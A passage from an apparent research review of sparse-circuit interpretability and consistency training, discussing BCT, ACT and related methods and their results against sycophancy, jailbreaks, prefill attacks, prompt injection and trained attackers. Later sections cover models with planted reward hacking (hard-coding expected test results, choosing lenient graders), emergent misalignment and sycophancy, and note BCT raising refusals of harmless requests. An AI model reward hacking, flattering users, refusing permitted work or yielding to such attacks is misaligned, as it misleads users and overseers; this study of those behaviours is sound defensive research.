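Leo Gao (2025), in a post with the same title as the paper, describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". The search keeps the same nodes for every example of a task, so one circuit has to handle them all. That alone doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism, since Rai and colleagues found a single circuit that handled a mixture of addition and boxes tasks. But the string circuit has little room for a second mechanism, because the same neurons and attention head handle both kinds of quotation mark and only the sign of one signal changes.

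The list circuit shows that sparse connections do not always eliminate duplicates. Two successive attention layers write the measure of depth to the same place in the residual stream. One head in the second layer repeats nearly the same computation as the first layer, and another copies the first layer's result. To simplify their diagram, Gao and colleagues removed the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first layer's.

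They checked that the duplicate was mostly redundant. Removing its signal raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. But they warn that merging nodes like this can hide superposition. If two nodes behave the same way on a task's examples but take part in different computations elsewhere, a diagram that merges them makes the network look more uniform than it is.

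Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compare reuse in dense and sparse models more directly. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write steps in short logical proofs. Simple problems used one rule, for example to prove "p and q" from p and q. Compound problems combined rules, for example to prove "(p and q) or r".

Sheng and Fu found circuits for the simple problems and tested how well those circuits alone could handle the compound ones. As controls, they kept circuits for less relevant simple problems or a random selection of parts of the same size:

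| Parts kept | Predictions retained, dense model | Predictions retained, 75% of weights zero |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the rules in the problem | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| Circuits for other problems | 77.4% | 72.2% |
| Random parts | 29.8% | 33.2% |

Both models reused parts from the simple problems, the sparse one no more than the dense one. The gap between relevant and irrelevant circuits was slightly larger in the sparse model (20 percentage points, compared with 15), so its circuits may have been somewhat more specialised. But in related models trained on more varied problems, the circuits for compound problems contained between half and three quarters of the available parts, and circuits that large overlap easily. A model with 75% of its weights at zero is also far less sparse than one with 99.9% at zero.

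Reuse wasn't complete either. Sheng and Fu removed the parts of a sparse model that were in the circuit for a compound problem but not in the circuits for its simple components. Accuracy on the compound problems fell from nearly 100% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the problem, while accuracy on the simple ones stayed above 99%. We would expect this if the model needs extra steps to combine two rules, so incomplete reuse isn't necessarily a fault.

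The models' handling of problems was less uniform, and more seriously so, when the presentation changed. Average accuracy across the dense and 75% sparse models fell from 95.8% on problems in the usual format to 1.3% when the problems used different labels and 2.9% when the goal came first, although the logic was unchanged. Any similarity among the sparse model's circuits didn't make it treat two ways of writing the same problem alike.

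Sheng and Fu also found that a measure of shared mechanisms can depend on something as trivial as how ties are broken. They compared the ten most important attention heads in the dense and sparse models, using the same overlap measure as Franco and colleagues. The overlap was 0.67 when they broke ties by head number, but only 0.03 when they broke them at random. A claim that sparsity makes circuits more alike therefore needs a comparison with chance and a causal test.

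### Limiting active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. They trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each MLP block had 8,192 neurons but kept only the 8 most active at each token. To measure how easy the neurons were to interpret, they had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most. The language model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new texts.

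Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted stories equally well and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the improvement seems to come from limiting activity rather than from the large number of neurons. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to predict text equally well.

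They also found small circuits. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability that the full model gave to "eat" as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit explained a single prediction, so two similar sentences could each have a 12-neuron circuit with no neurons in common.

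Reducing neurons' activity doesn't guarantee that they become easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues note that softmax linear units, an earlier design that reduced average activity, could hide neurons with several meanings instead of eliminating them.

### Training with sparse autoencoders

A less direct approach is to train a model so that another tool can explain its activations with few features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a model's activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from that list. For activations x, one common version computes

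features = TopK(Ex + b)

reconstruction = D · features + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c, and TopK keeps only the largest features. If the autoencoder works well, researchers can describe an activation with a few features that each have a recognisable meaning, even when single neurons don't.

Researchers usually train autoencoders on a finished model. One small experiment trained a model and its autoencoders together and added the autoencoders' errors to the model's own loss, which rewarded activations that a few features could reconstruct. The model was a four-layer version of GPT-2 that predicted Shakespeare's works one letter at a time, with only 64 numbers in the residual stream at each position. There was an autoencoder at each end of every layer, with a target of about 10 active features. To stop the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations,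 the researchers measured the reconstruction error relative to the activations' size.

They then discarded those autoencoders and trained new ones on this model and on an ordinary one. They measured the number of active features and how much the model's prediction loss rose when reconstructions replaced its activations. Across ten pairs of models, the penalty usually led to a smaller rise in loss for the same number of active features, although the improvement was unreliable at one layer. The penalised models also predicted text slightly better, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting to a small dataset.

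The main comparison used about 50 active features, which is not very sparse for a list of only 64 numbers. The measures also don't test what the features mean. The researchers acknowledge that a model could improve on both measures by packing several concepts into one feature, making that feature harder to interpret, though they saw no sign of this. The penalty would also be low if a model used a few clear features on each of two similar inputs but different features for each, even though the processing would not be uniform.

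### Bringing sparsity to existing models

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" placed before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back.

Training rewards accurate translations. It also rewards mixtures of the two models, in which one model starts the computation and the other finishes it, when their output matches the dense model's. Each mixture switches between the models only once, because testing every possible combination would take too much compute.

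To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues chose a channel in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They gave both models a string that began with a double mark, calculated how the channel would change if the mark were single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

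The dense model therefore responds to the translated signals, but this doesn't show that it normally computes them by the same steps as the sparse model. If the dense model used two mechanisms for similar inputs, a sparse model with one mechanism might still match its activations and outputs fairly well. An overseer would then think the dense model is simpler than it is. A better test would be to predict a failure from the sparse circuit and look for it in the dense model, on inputs not used for the bridges or the circuit search.

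Draye and colleagues added a gate to every attention link in existing models, then trained each model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. If the loss rose above the target, the training procedure automatically put more weight on accuracy. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention links, and OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo.

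Circuits also became smaller. To copy a letter from a repeated sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across several tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The penalty removed links directly, so the reduction in heads is better evidence of simpler computation. This method works on much larger models than training with sparse weights does, but it leaves the MLP blocks dense. It also changes the model, so the original may work differently, and an overseer who studies the sparse version should deploy that version.

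Sparse circuits may not always require special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's computations as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. If so, dense models are hard to explain partly because of the tools researchers use.

### The rest of the network

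A clear circuit for one task explains only some of what its parts do. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six main channels of the list circuit have 283 connections, and the simplified diagram shows only four. Gao and colleagues think researchers might be able to find the string circuit without examples of the task, but probably not the list circuit.

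Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

Each rule was tested by deleting the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then only where it applied. A good rule had to prevent at least 75% of the damage in the first case and no more than 25% in the second. It also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens and had to keep working on new text.

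In the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of a sample of nonzero weights passed. The fairest comparison is between two models that Drori trained on the same stories with the same design. In that comparison, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. Sparsity therefore seems to make a network easier to interpret outside the chosen tasks too, but most nonzero weights still had no short explanation.

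Some of those weights may have explanations that the method couldn't express, because its rules looked only at nearby tokens. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, so an overseer could know that a weight affects predictions after "import" without knowing which words it makes more likely.

One neuron in the Python model appears to detect numbers, judging by its activations. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined its nine incoming weights and found separate rules for numbers with one, two and three digits, along with some more general rules. An overseer who looked only at the neuron's activations might assume that the model recognises all numbers in the same way. Sparse weights made the separate rules easier to find, but training had not removed them.

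## Experiments with consistency training

Consistency training, unlike modularity losses and sparsity penalties, compares pairs of inputs that someone has decided the model should treat alike. Of the three approaches, it is therefore the closest to training directly for mechanistic uniformity. Researchers have already applied it to large language models.

### Matching answers and matching activations

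James Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024 to make models less susceptible to hints in a prompt. Irpan and colleagues later used pairs like the following. The clean prompt is "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and the wrapped prompt puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of it. BCT then works as follows:

1. Give the untrained model the clean prompt and record its answer, for example "(B)".
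2. Give the model the wrapped prompt and calculate how probable it makes that recorded answer.
3. Adjust the weights to make the answer more probable.
4. Do the same for the other pairs, usually going through the data once.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

BCT loss = − sum over wrapped prompts of log p(recorded answer | wrapped prompt)

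If the model gives "(B)" a probability of 0.3 on the wrapped prompt, the loss is 1.20, and if it gives 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The training doesn't require the correct answer, so a model that gets the clean question wrong learns to give the same wrong answer to the wrapped one.

The recorded answers should come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers, its accuracy was 89.1%.

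Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't need target answers, because its loss is the squared distance between the model's residual streams at the final tokens that the two prompts share. In the example, those tokens include the whole question, so ACT trains the model to process "What is 2+2?" as if the user hadn't stated a preference.

### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four open Gemma models from Google and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode turned off. To measure sycophancy, they had the user suggest a wrong answer to MMLU questions, which the training had not used. They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. For these they trained on 830 to 1,330 examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The jailbreak figures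 below come from a test set called ClearHarm, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | Avoids sycophancy: untrained | ACT | BCT | Jailbreaks that work: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
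| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods reduce sycophancy equally well. This is fair for the Gemma models, where the results differ by at most 2.4 points. On Gemini, though, ACT hardly changed sycophancy and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 87.8%.

ACT also achieved much less than exactly matching the activations would. In Gemma-2-2B, it gave about two fifths of the improvement that Irpan and colleagues got by swapping in clean activations at every position in the prompt.

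BCT was clearly better against jailbreaks, but it also made models refuse harmless requests more often. On a set of 105 harmless prompts that look harmful, Gemini answered 98.1% before training, 95.2% after ACT and 73.1% after BCT. The usual way to limit this side effect is to mix examples of harmless requests into the training data, which Irpan and colleagues had not done.

### Similar behaviour from different changes

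After training, the ACT and BCT versions of Gemma-3-4B were almost equally resistant to sycophancy, at 73.3% and 74.0%, but the two methods seem to have changed the model differently inside. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses during training and found that ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss, while BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart. If both methods had made the same internal change, each should have reduced the other's loss.

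This is good evidence that similar behaviour doesn't require similar mechanisms. An overseer who looked only at answers would think that BCT had made the model treat the two prompts more alike, but it had done the opposite by the measure ACT uses. That measure has limits, since squared distance also grows if all the activations get larger. Swapping activations between the two prompts in each trained model would show whether the extra distance affects the answer.

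Gemini usually refused jailbreaks outright after BCT, whereas after ACT it more often played along with a role-play request while withholding the dangerous information. Irpan and colleagues suggest that BCT makes responses less varied because it trains on specific words.

Training Gemini with both BCT and ACT gave almost the same results as BCT alone. Jailbreaks worked 6.6% of the time with both methods and 5.7% with BCT alone. ACT's loss had a weight of only 0.0001 in these experiments, so BCT may have dominated the training.

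### Matching MLP activations and attention

Gautam and colleagues added two methods that match other parts of a transformer. One of these, MLP consistency training, uses the MLP blocks, which expand the residual stream at each position into a longer list of numbers before compressing it. The method matches the longer lists for clean and wrapped prompts, using cosine distance. Because the MLP weights are frozen, training has to change the information that reaches those blocks.

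Attention consistency training matches where each attention head looks. For every token, a head divides its attention among the tokens up to that point, and the shares add up to 1. The method compares the shares P on the clean prompt with the shares Q on the wrapped prompt, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) is the sum of p · log(p/m) over the tokens, and measures how far P is from the average M. If a head puts 80% of its attention on the question and 20% on the answer options in the clean prompt, and the reverse in the wrapped prompt, the divergence is about 0.19. It ranges from 0 for identical patterns to ln 2, or about 0.69, for patterns with no overlap.

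An attention head can have the same attention pattern on two inputs and still copy different information. If an earlier layer has already added the user's opinion to the representations of the question's tokens, the head can copy that opinion while attending to the same tokens.

### Six kinds of pressure on a model

Gautam and colleagues tested these methods against six threats. The first two were sycophancy and jailbreaks. The third was a list of facts that leads the model to take on a historical or fictional figure's identity. The fourth was the prefill attack, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply. In the fifth, a user keeps rejecting the model's answers until it starts to write as if distressed. The sixth was a phrase that triggers bad behaviour learned in earlier training.

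The table gives the main results in percent, averaged over several models for sycophancy, jailbreaks and prefill attacks:

| Measure (lower is better) | Untrained | BCT | ACT | MLP matching | Attention matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the user's suggestion, relative to before | 100 | 78 | 4 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Jailbreaks that work (ClearHarm) | 35 | 36 | not clearly reported | 37 | 27 |
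| Takes on a harmful figure's identity | 93 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| Extra compliance caused by a prefill | 44 | 0 | 65 | not tested alone | 41 |
| Distressed replies after 20 rejections | 62 | 0 | 90 | 89 | 85 |

BCT also reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero on the sixth threat when the trigger phrase was present. Gautam and colleagues did not report results for the other methods on this threat.

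The three activation-level methods almost eliminated the kind of sycophancy used in training. They reduced sycophancy much less on a separate set of questions from Anthropic, where a model with no sycophancy would score 50%. The untrained models averaged 90%, and those trained with ACT averaged 80%. About three quarters of the excess over 50% remained, even though ACT removed 96% of the effect in the main test. The training apparently taught the models to ignore one form of suggestion more than suggestions in general.

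BCT's poor result on sycophancy in Gautam and colleagues' experiment conflicts with Irpan and colleagues' finding. Both teams trained Gemma-3-4B, but Gautam and colleagues found that BCT barely changed the effect of the suggestion on MMLU questions (0.520 before, 0.524 after). Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and kept the best run, while Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of the model's own weights. These differences may explain the conflict, so the comparison isn't strong evidence that matching activations is inherently better than BCT at reducing sycophancy.

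The averages also hide large differences between models. Attention matching cut successful jailbreaks from 51% to 23% in Gemma-3-4B but raised them from 6% to 27% in Qwen3-4B, which initially refused almost everything.

In the identity test, MLP matching was as effective as BCT at stopping the model from taking on a figure's identity. Another language model scored the model's answers to two moral questions from 0 to 100. After BCT, the answers scored 100 with every figure's facts. After MLP matching, they scored 100 for each of the 24 harmful figures but 60 for each of the 20 harmless ones, which had averaged 90 before training. So the model still processed the two groups of facts differently, even though it no longer claimed to be anyone else.

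### Where matching activations fails

A prefill attack doesn't change the prompt's activations, so ACT had nothing to correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate barely changed, going from 52% to 50%. In Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 36% to 80%, and the lack of anything to correct doesn't explain that increase.

BCT can compare the model's next-word predictions, which do change. Gautam and colleagues trained each model to keep its next-word probabilities after every attacker-written word close to those it would have had at the start of its own reply. After this training, the attack had no effect on either model. They also trained on a few ordinary refusals, so consistency training may not explain the whole result.

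Matching activations does not work for frustration because the clean prompt contains only the question, while the wrapped version is a long conversation. The tokens compared included the model's latest answer and the user's latest rejection, neither of which appears in the clean prompt. Gautam and colleagues argue that this leaves the target poorly defined, since many sets of activations can satisfy the loss without making the model calm. They add that the activations related to distress probably lie in a few directions, while these losses push on all directions equally.

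The harm was smaller than it appears in the table. Ordinary instruction training, with no consistency loss, also raised the share of distressed replies in these chats, from 62% to 78%, so some of the increase after activation matching may come from further training of any kind. On maths puzzles, the same methods left the share of distressed final replies roughly unchanged, but the average distress score over the conversation rose from 4.5 out of 10 to between 5.3 and 6.1. In a variant where the model could issue a command to delete itself, all three methods made it do so less often on the puzzles.

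BCT reduced distressed replies to 0% on both sets. Its training targets were calm answers from the untrained model, some of which another model had edited for tone. The loss rewards calm words, whether or not the internal steps that produced the distressed replies are still active.

Another test suggests that BCT hadn't taught the model a general rule for ignoring context. Gautam and colleagues gave facts about five notorious figures to the version they had trained on frustration. Although the order of the facts and the question shouldn't matter, the trained model's average alignment score was higher than the untrained model's when the facts came first (62.5 versus 52.6) and lower when they came after the question (48.0 versus 77.8).

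### Whether the methods share a pathway

Gautam and colleagues also looked at what each method changes inside Gemma-3-4B. They ran the untrained and trained versions on the same 300 sycophancy prompts and calculated the average shift in the last token's activations. They then used cosine similarity to compare the directions of these shifts across methods.

ACT, MLP matching and attention matching moved the activations in much the same direction. In layer 13, the average similarity between their directions was about 0.75 for attention outputs and 0.79 for MLP outputs. BCT's direction was unrelated to theirs in layer 13 and partly opposite in the MLP output of layer 28, with similarities between −0.22 and −0.45.

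A single linear formula predicted the change in the MLP output from the change in the attention output for all three activation-level methods. The same kind of formula explained only 20% of the variation in a model given ordinary instruction training. Gautam and colleagues therefore describe the three methods as sharing one linear pathway through the residual stream, and say that BCT writes to the same stream in a different direction.

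The evidence that the three methods make similar changes is fairly strong. Training with any one of them also reduced the losses of the other two, and adding one method's direction to the untrained model reproduced the later shifts that the other two cause.

Two causal tests provide weaker evidence about mechanism than they seem to. In the first, Gautam and colleagues added a method's direction at an early layer and subtracted the resulting change in the residual stream at a later one. This removed almost all of the effect for all four methods. But later layers receive nearly everything through the residual stream, so undoing the change there should restore the original behaviour whatever the mechanism is. In the second, they copied the ACT-trained model's residual stream at layer 26 into the untrained model, which recovered 78% of ACT's gain in accuracy. The stream may already contain most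 of the decision by that layer, so the result shows that the corrected answer is available there but not how the model worked it out.

The contrast with BCT has a more serious weakness. BCT had not reduced sycophancy on MMLU questions in this model, so the comparison seems to be between three methods that worked and one that didn't. An ineffective method would probably move the activations in a different direction anyway. Irpan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms, because both methods worked in that experiment.

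These measurements compare a model before and after training. They show a shared pathway, in that three losses lead to similar changes. They don't show mechanistic uniformity, which would require the changed model to process clean and wrapped prompts by the same steps.

### Reasoning models

Irpan and colleagues turned Gemini's reasoning off. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives a misleading prompt more chances to influence them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared ACT and BCT on five reasoning models with about 1.7 to 20 billion parameters.

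Each of their wrapped prompts was a complete rewrite of a harmful request, so the two versions shared no words. The only tokens they shared were about six markers at the end that close the user's turn and open the model's. ACT matched activations at those markers, and BCT trained on the full reasoning and answer. Both had an extra loss that kept behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. For ACT, this limits the drift in clean-prompt activations that the original loss allowed.

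About 100 training pairs per model were enough for a strong defence against jailbreaks. On four of the five models trained with ACT, no more than 4% of a fixed set of jailbreaks worked. Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. Attackers succeeded almost every time against undefended models, but almost never against three of the models trained with ACT. BCT was less reliable. General knowledge scores stayed within a few points of the original models' scores, and were slightly lower with ACT than with BCT.

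The experiments also covered prompt injection, in which text that the model is supposed to process contains instructions of its own. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, 4.4% of one set of fixed attacks succeeded after BCT, compared with 29.6% after ACT. Against an attacker trained on the defended model, ACT did better, with 37.0% of attacks succeeding compared with 57.4% for BCT. A developer who tested only the fixed attacks would have chosen the method that was weaker against the trained attacker. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT was more robust but reduced accuracy on the task itself. Neither method protected Gemma 4 well against the trained attacker.

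Shah and colleagues then tested whether each method's refusals depended on the model's reasoning. They gave the defended models reasoning in which the undefended model had concluded that it should comply, and let them write only the final answer. The BCT models often complied, while the ACT models still refused. Refusal after BCT seems to depend on the model first reasoning its way to it, whereas ACT moves at least part of the decision to before the reasoning starts. Two models could therefore refuse the same ordinary jailbreaks but behave differently when something interferes with their reasoning.

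ACT's change can be described as one direction per layer. Shah and colleagues computed each direction in Qwen3-8B by averaging the difference between the trained and untrained activations at the shared markers. Adding the direction to the untrained model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model removed the defence. Adding it at moderate strengths caused almost no refusals of harmless requests, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them.

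A direction like this gives an overseer something concrete to monitor. The model may still process the disguise, since ACT matched activations at only about six tokens, and those at earlier tokens can still carry the effects of the rewriting. The model may have become better at recognising the harmful request behind the disguise, or it may have learned to refuse prompts that look rewritten.

### One answer for every question

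All these methods compare the model with a fixed record of its earlier behaviour. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, describe what happened without such a record. When they reworded 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, changed its answer on 23 of them (14.6%).

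Their first loss only compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for the two wordings, p and q:

consistency loss = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

If the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.9 for one wording and 0.6 for the other, the loss is about 0.27. This loss doesn't prevent collapse. Within one pass through the data, the model was answering "Yes" to every question, regardless of the X-ray. Its accuracy fell to chance while its consistency was almost perfect.

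To repair this, they added a second term with equal weight:

accuracy loss = −log p(correct answer) − log q(correct answer)

If the correct answer is "No" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for both wordings, the consistency loss is 0 but the accuracy loss is about 9.2. When trained on both losses, the model changed its answer on only 7 of the 158 questions (4.4%). Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, which could easily be due to chance. On X-rays from a Spanish dataset not used in training, changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Unlike BCT and ACT, this method requires correct answers for training.

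Sadanandan and Behzadan had first looked for an internal cause. The model strongly favoured "Yes" when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but leaned slightly towards "No" when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature in layer 17 whose activation was 0 for the first wording and 268 for the second. Removing this difference reversed 28% of the shift between the answers, compared with 8% for randomly chosen features.

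On another image, the feature was active when the question was whether a finding was present and inactive when the question was whether the model could rule it out. Those questions need opposite answers, so a model has to distinguish them somewhere, and the feature isn't simply a fault.

Training the early layers made the answers more consistent than training near this feature. Adjusting layers 0 to 10 reduced the gap between the model's preferences for the two wordings by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19. The early layers may keep the difference in wording from reaching layer 17, but we can't tell from matching answers whether they do.

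### Wordings and tasks outside the training set

To test how far such improvements carry over, Sadrieh (*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026) trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on several phrasings of each instruction, then evaluated them on new tasks with new phrasings.

Training on different phrasings often changes the same weights in different ways. In Llama-3.2-1B, the updates from at least two phrasings had opposite signs on 57% of the weights, and the averaged update was about a fifth smaller than the individual updates were on average. The updates still conflicted much less than chance would predict, since five random updates would conflict on 94% of the weights. They conflicted most in the early layers, which are closest to the exact wording.

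One method in the comparison penalised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's outputs for different phrasings. In both Llama models, it produced the most consistent outputs of any method on the trained tasks and phrasings, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. It gave Llama-3.1-8B the best performance of any method, but both Qwen models performed worse with it than after training on a single phrasing.

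Another method took the activations at the last token of the answer, pulling together those for two phrasings of the same example and pushing apart those for different examples. The activations grouped by meaning at that token, as intended, but hardly did so at the end of the prompt, where a deployed model has to begin its answer.

Sadrieh then moved the loss to the end of the prompt in the two smaller models. This looked promising because, across all the methods, models whose activations grouped by meaning at that point also tended to be more accurate. The grouping score there rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 in both models, while the grouping at the end of the answer almost vanished. One model lost 4.4 points on the main performance score, and neither became less sensitive to wording, even though better grouping had gone together with more stable answers in models not trained on that measure.

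Changing how the updates combine worked better in the two small models. For each weight, Sadrieh discarded the smallest updates, found which direction had the larger total among the rest, and averaged only the updates in that direction. If two phrasings push a weight by +3 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1 and this method gives +3. The method roughly halved how much the score on a given example varied between phrasings, although it did not explicitly reward matching outputs or activations. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which he trained with small add-on matrices.

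## Tests on models with planted faults

Consistency training copies a model's behaviour from one setting to another, so its value depends on the behaviour it copies. Irpan and colleagues worked with models that usually answered clean prompts well, and they note that the training makes existing good behaviour more robust but doesn't teach new good behaviour. It could also make existing bad behaviour more robust.

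Africa and Mani, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this on 108 model organisms, which are models in which researchers plant a known fault. They planted four faults in five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each combination. They also planted each fault once in each of two 70-billion-parameter models.

### Four faults and seven methods

| Fault | Training that planted it | Test | Average rate after planting |
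|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | Examples of gaming a test, such as hard-coding the expected results | 24 tasks, for example whether the model picks the most lenient grader | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after narrow training) | 3,000 examples of risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
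| Spurious correlation (relying on an accidental cue) | Restaurant reviews in which only the positive ones mention "ambiance" | 4,279 reviews that break this pattern | 40.3% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's answer is right and the model confirms it | Similar problems in which the user's answer is wrong | 77.6% |

Two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT. In the other five, the faulty model answers new prompts and then trains on a selected or revised set of its own answers:

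- Self-confidence keeps whichever of three answers has the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different sampling procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and one in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer only if at least one of the others agrees with it.
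- Self-refinement has the model draft an answer and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its own answer from 0 to 5 and adds the grade to the training text.

### Two faults shrank and one grew

The table gives the average change in each fault's rate for the five smaller models, in percentage points. A negative number means the fault became less common.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
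|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |

Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani used the share of runs that improved as their main measure. Across all methods and models, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. They report 602 runs, but their tables add up to 682 because the tables list 80 runs each for ACT and BCT, while the text gives 80 as the total for both. The paper's earlier title, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, fits these mixed results better than the final one, which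 mentions only entrenchment.

Much of the apparent benefit comes from ACT and BCT. Without them and the two large models, reward hacking fell in 72 of 125 runs (58%), which could be due to chance. The share of runs in which sycophancy fell hardly changes, at 24%. But this measure counts runs with no change as not improving, and some models may already have agreed with nearly every wrong answer, so they had little room to get worse.

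The average rise in sycophancy under the five self-training methods also depends heavily on one model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in its instruction-tuned version, which was trained to follow requests. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects strongly against this effect, though it made little difference to reward hacking. However, the average rise across all five small models was only 4.1 points, so sycophancy in the other three must have risen by about 0.3 points on average. At least two of those three seem to have had no instruction tuning either, so its absence may not explain the rise in Llama-3.1-8B.

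As a side effect, the training increased compliance with harmful requests. The average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A higher score means that the model complied more, though one appendix describes the increase as improved safety.

### Whether ACT and BCT damaged the models

ACT and BCT had the largest effects, but some of those effects may have come from making the models less capable. The models averaged 28% on MMLU after ACT and 26% after BCT, where guessing would give 25%. Models trained with the other methods averaged about 52%. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, however, ACT and BCT left accuracy almost unchanged.

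A loss of ability could produce most of this pattern. A model that can no longer program can't write code that games a test. The judge (the language model GPT-4o) discarded incoherent answers when scoring emergent misalignment, but when scoring sycophancy it could choose only between "agreed" and "corrected", and a model that can't work out a greatest common divisor can't correct the user. Measured reward hacking would then fall and measured sycophancy would rise, regardless of any change in the model's tendency to do either.

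The evidence for this damage isn't solid. Another table groups the other five methods' runs by model and gives averages between 25% and 42%, which is inconsistent with an overall average of 52%. But the damage is plausible, because Africa and Mani seem to take the clean activations from the model's current weights instead of the original ones, which gives less protection against collapse. Testing each model on plain divisor problems before and after training would show whether it had lost the ability to correct anyone.

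### Choosing the best-scored answer

Africa and Mani also prove a theorem about methods that choose the highest-scoring of k answers. For a given prompt, let

η(s) = probability that an answer with score s shows the fault

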